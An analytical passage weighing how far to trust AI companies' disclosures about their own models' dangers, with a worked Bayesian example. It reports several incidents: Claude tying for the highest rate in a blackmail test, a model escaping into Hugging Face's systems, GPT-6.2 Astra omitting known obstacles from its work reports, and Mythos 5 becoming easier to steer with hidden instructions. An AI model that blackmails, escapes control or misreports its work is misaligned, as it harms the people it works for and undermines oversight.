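Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person making them, because people rarely tell lies that hurt themselves. The same reasoning applies to companies, but only if it is clear what would damage them.

| Finding | How it could hurt Anthropic | How it could help Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | Governments might restrict a model that breaks codes | It shows what Mythos can do |
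| Blackmail test | Claude tied for the highest rate | It supports the case for regulation and shows that rivals have the same problem |
| Coding skill | Employers might limit AI coding tools | It makes Anthropic look candid, and programmers who never learn to code will need AI more |

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. A company that loses money from alarm would publish a warning 40% of the time if the danger is real and 2% of the time if it isn't. After seeing its warning, the reader should be about 95% confident in the danger. A company that profits from alarm would publish a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 45% of the time if it isn't. The same warning from this company should leave the reader only about 67% confident.

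If the reader considers both kinds of company equally likely, the answer is about 73%. Doubt about the motive therefore removes most of the extra weight that a finding against the company's interest would deserve. Anthropic faces this problem because it sells both capability and safety, and almost any warning helps one of them.

Motive matters much less when outsiders can check a finding, as they could with HAWK. Where they can't, the most convincing findings are those that make a model look both less useful and less safe. Simula picked out two such findings from the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5. The model had become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and worse at handling conversations about self-harm. Neither result suggests impressive power or helps a company known for safety. In Simula's view, Anthropic gave these and other results too little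 prominence.

This fits the idea that Anthropic talks more openly about the dangers of AI in general than about faults in its own products. But two faults in one card are weak evidence, and the coding study is evidence against the idea, because Anthropic published a separate article on an awkward finding about AI products.

### The same test for OpenAI

Many of OpenAI's warnings also advertise its models, although one might expect them to hurt the company more, and so be more believable, because it relies less than Anthropic on a reputation for safety. When OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, it admitted a danger, but it also told customers and investors that the model was good at research. Even the escape of one of its models into Hugging Face's systems, which seriously embarrassed OpenAI, showed the model's skill.

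OpenAI's disclosure that Astra more often omits known obstacles when reporting on its work is better evidence of candor. This flaw gives customers no reason to buy the model and makes it harder to supervise. Simula found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 report declines in safety comparable to those in Anthropic's card, so Anthropic is not the only company that publishes such results.

Sacks's argument about regulation also applies to OpenAI. The company's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to Mills. Such limits would tend to protect whichever companies are ahead, and OpenAI is one of them. They would also make sense if the danger is as great as staff at both companies told Axios.
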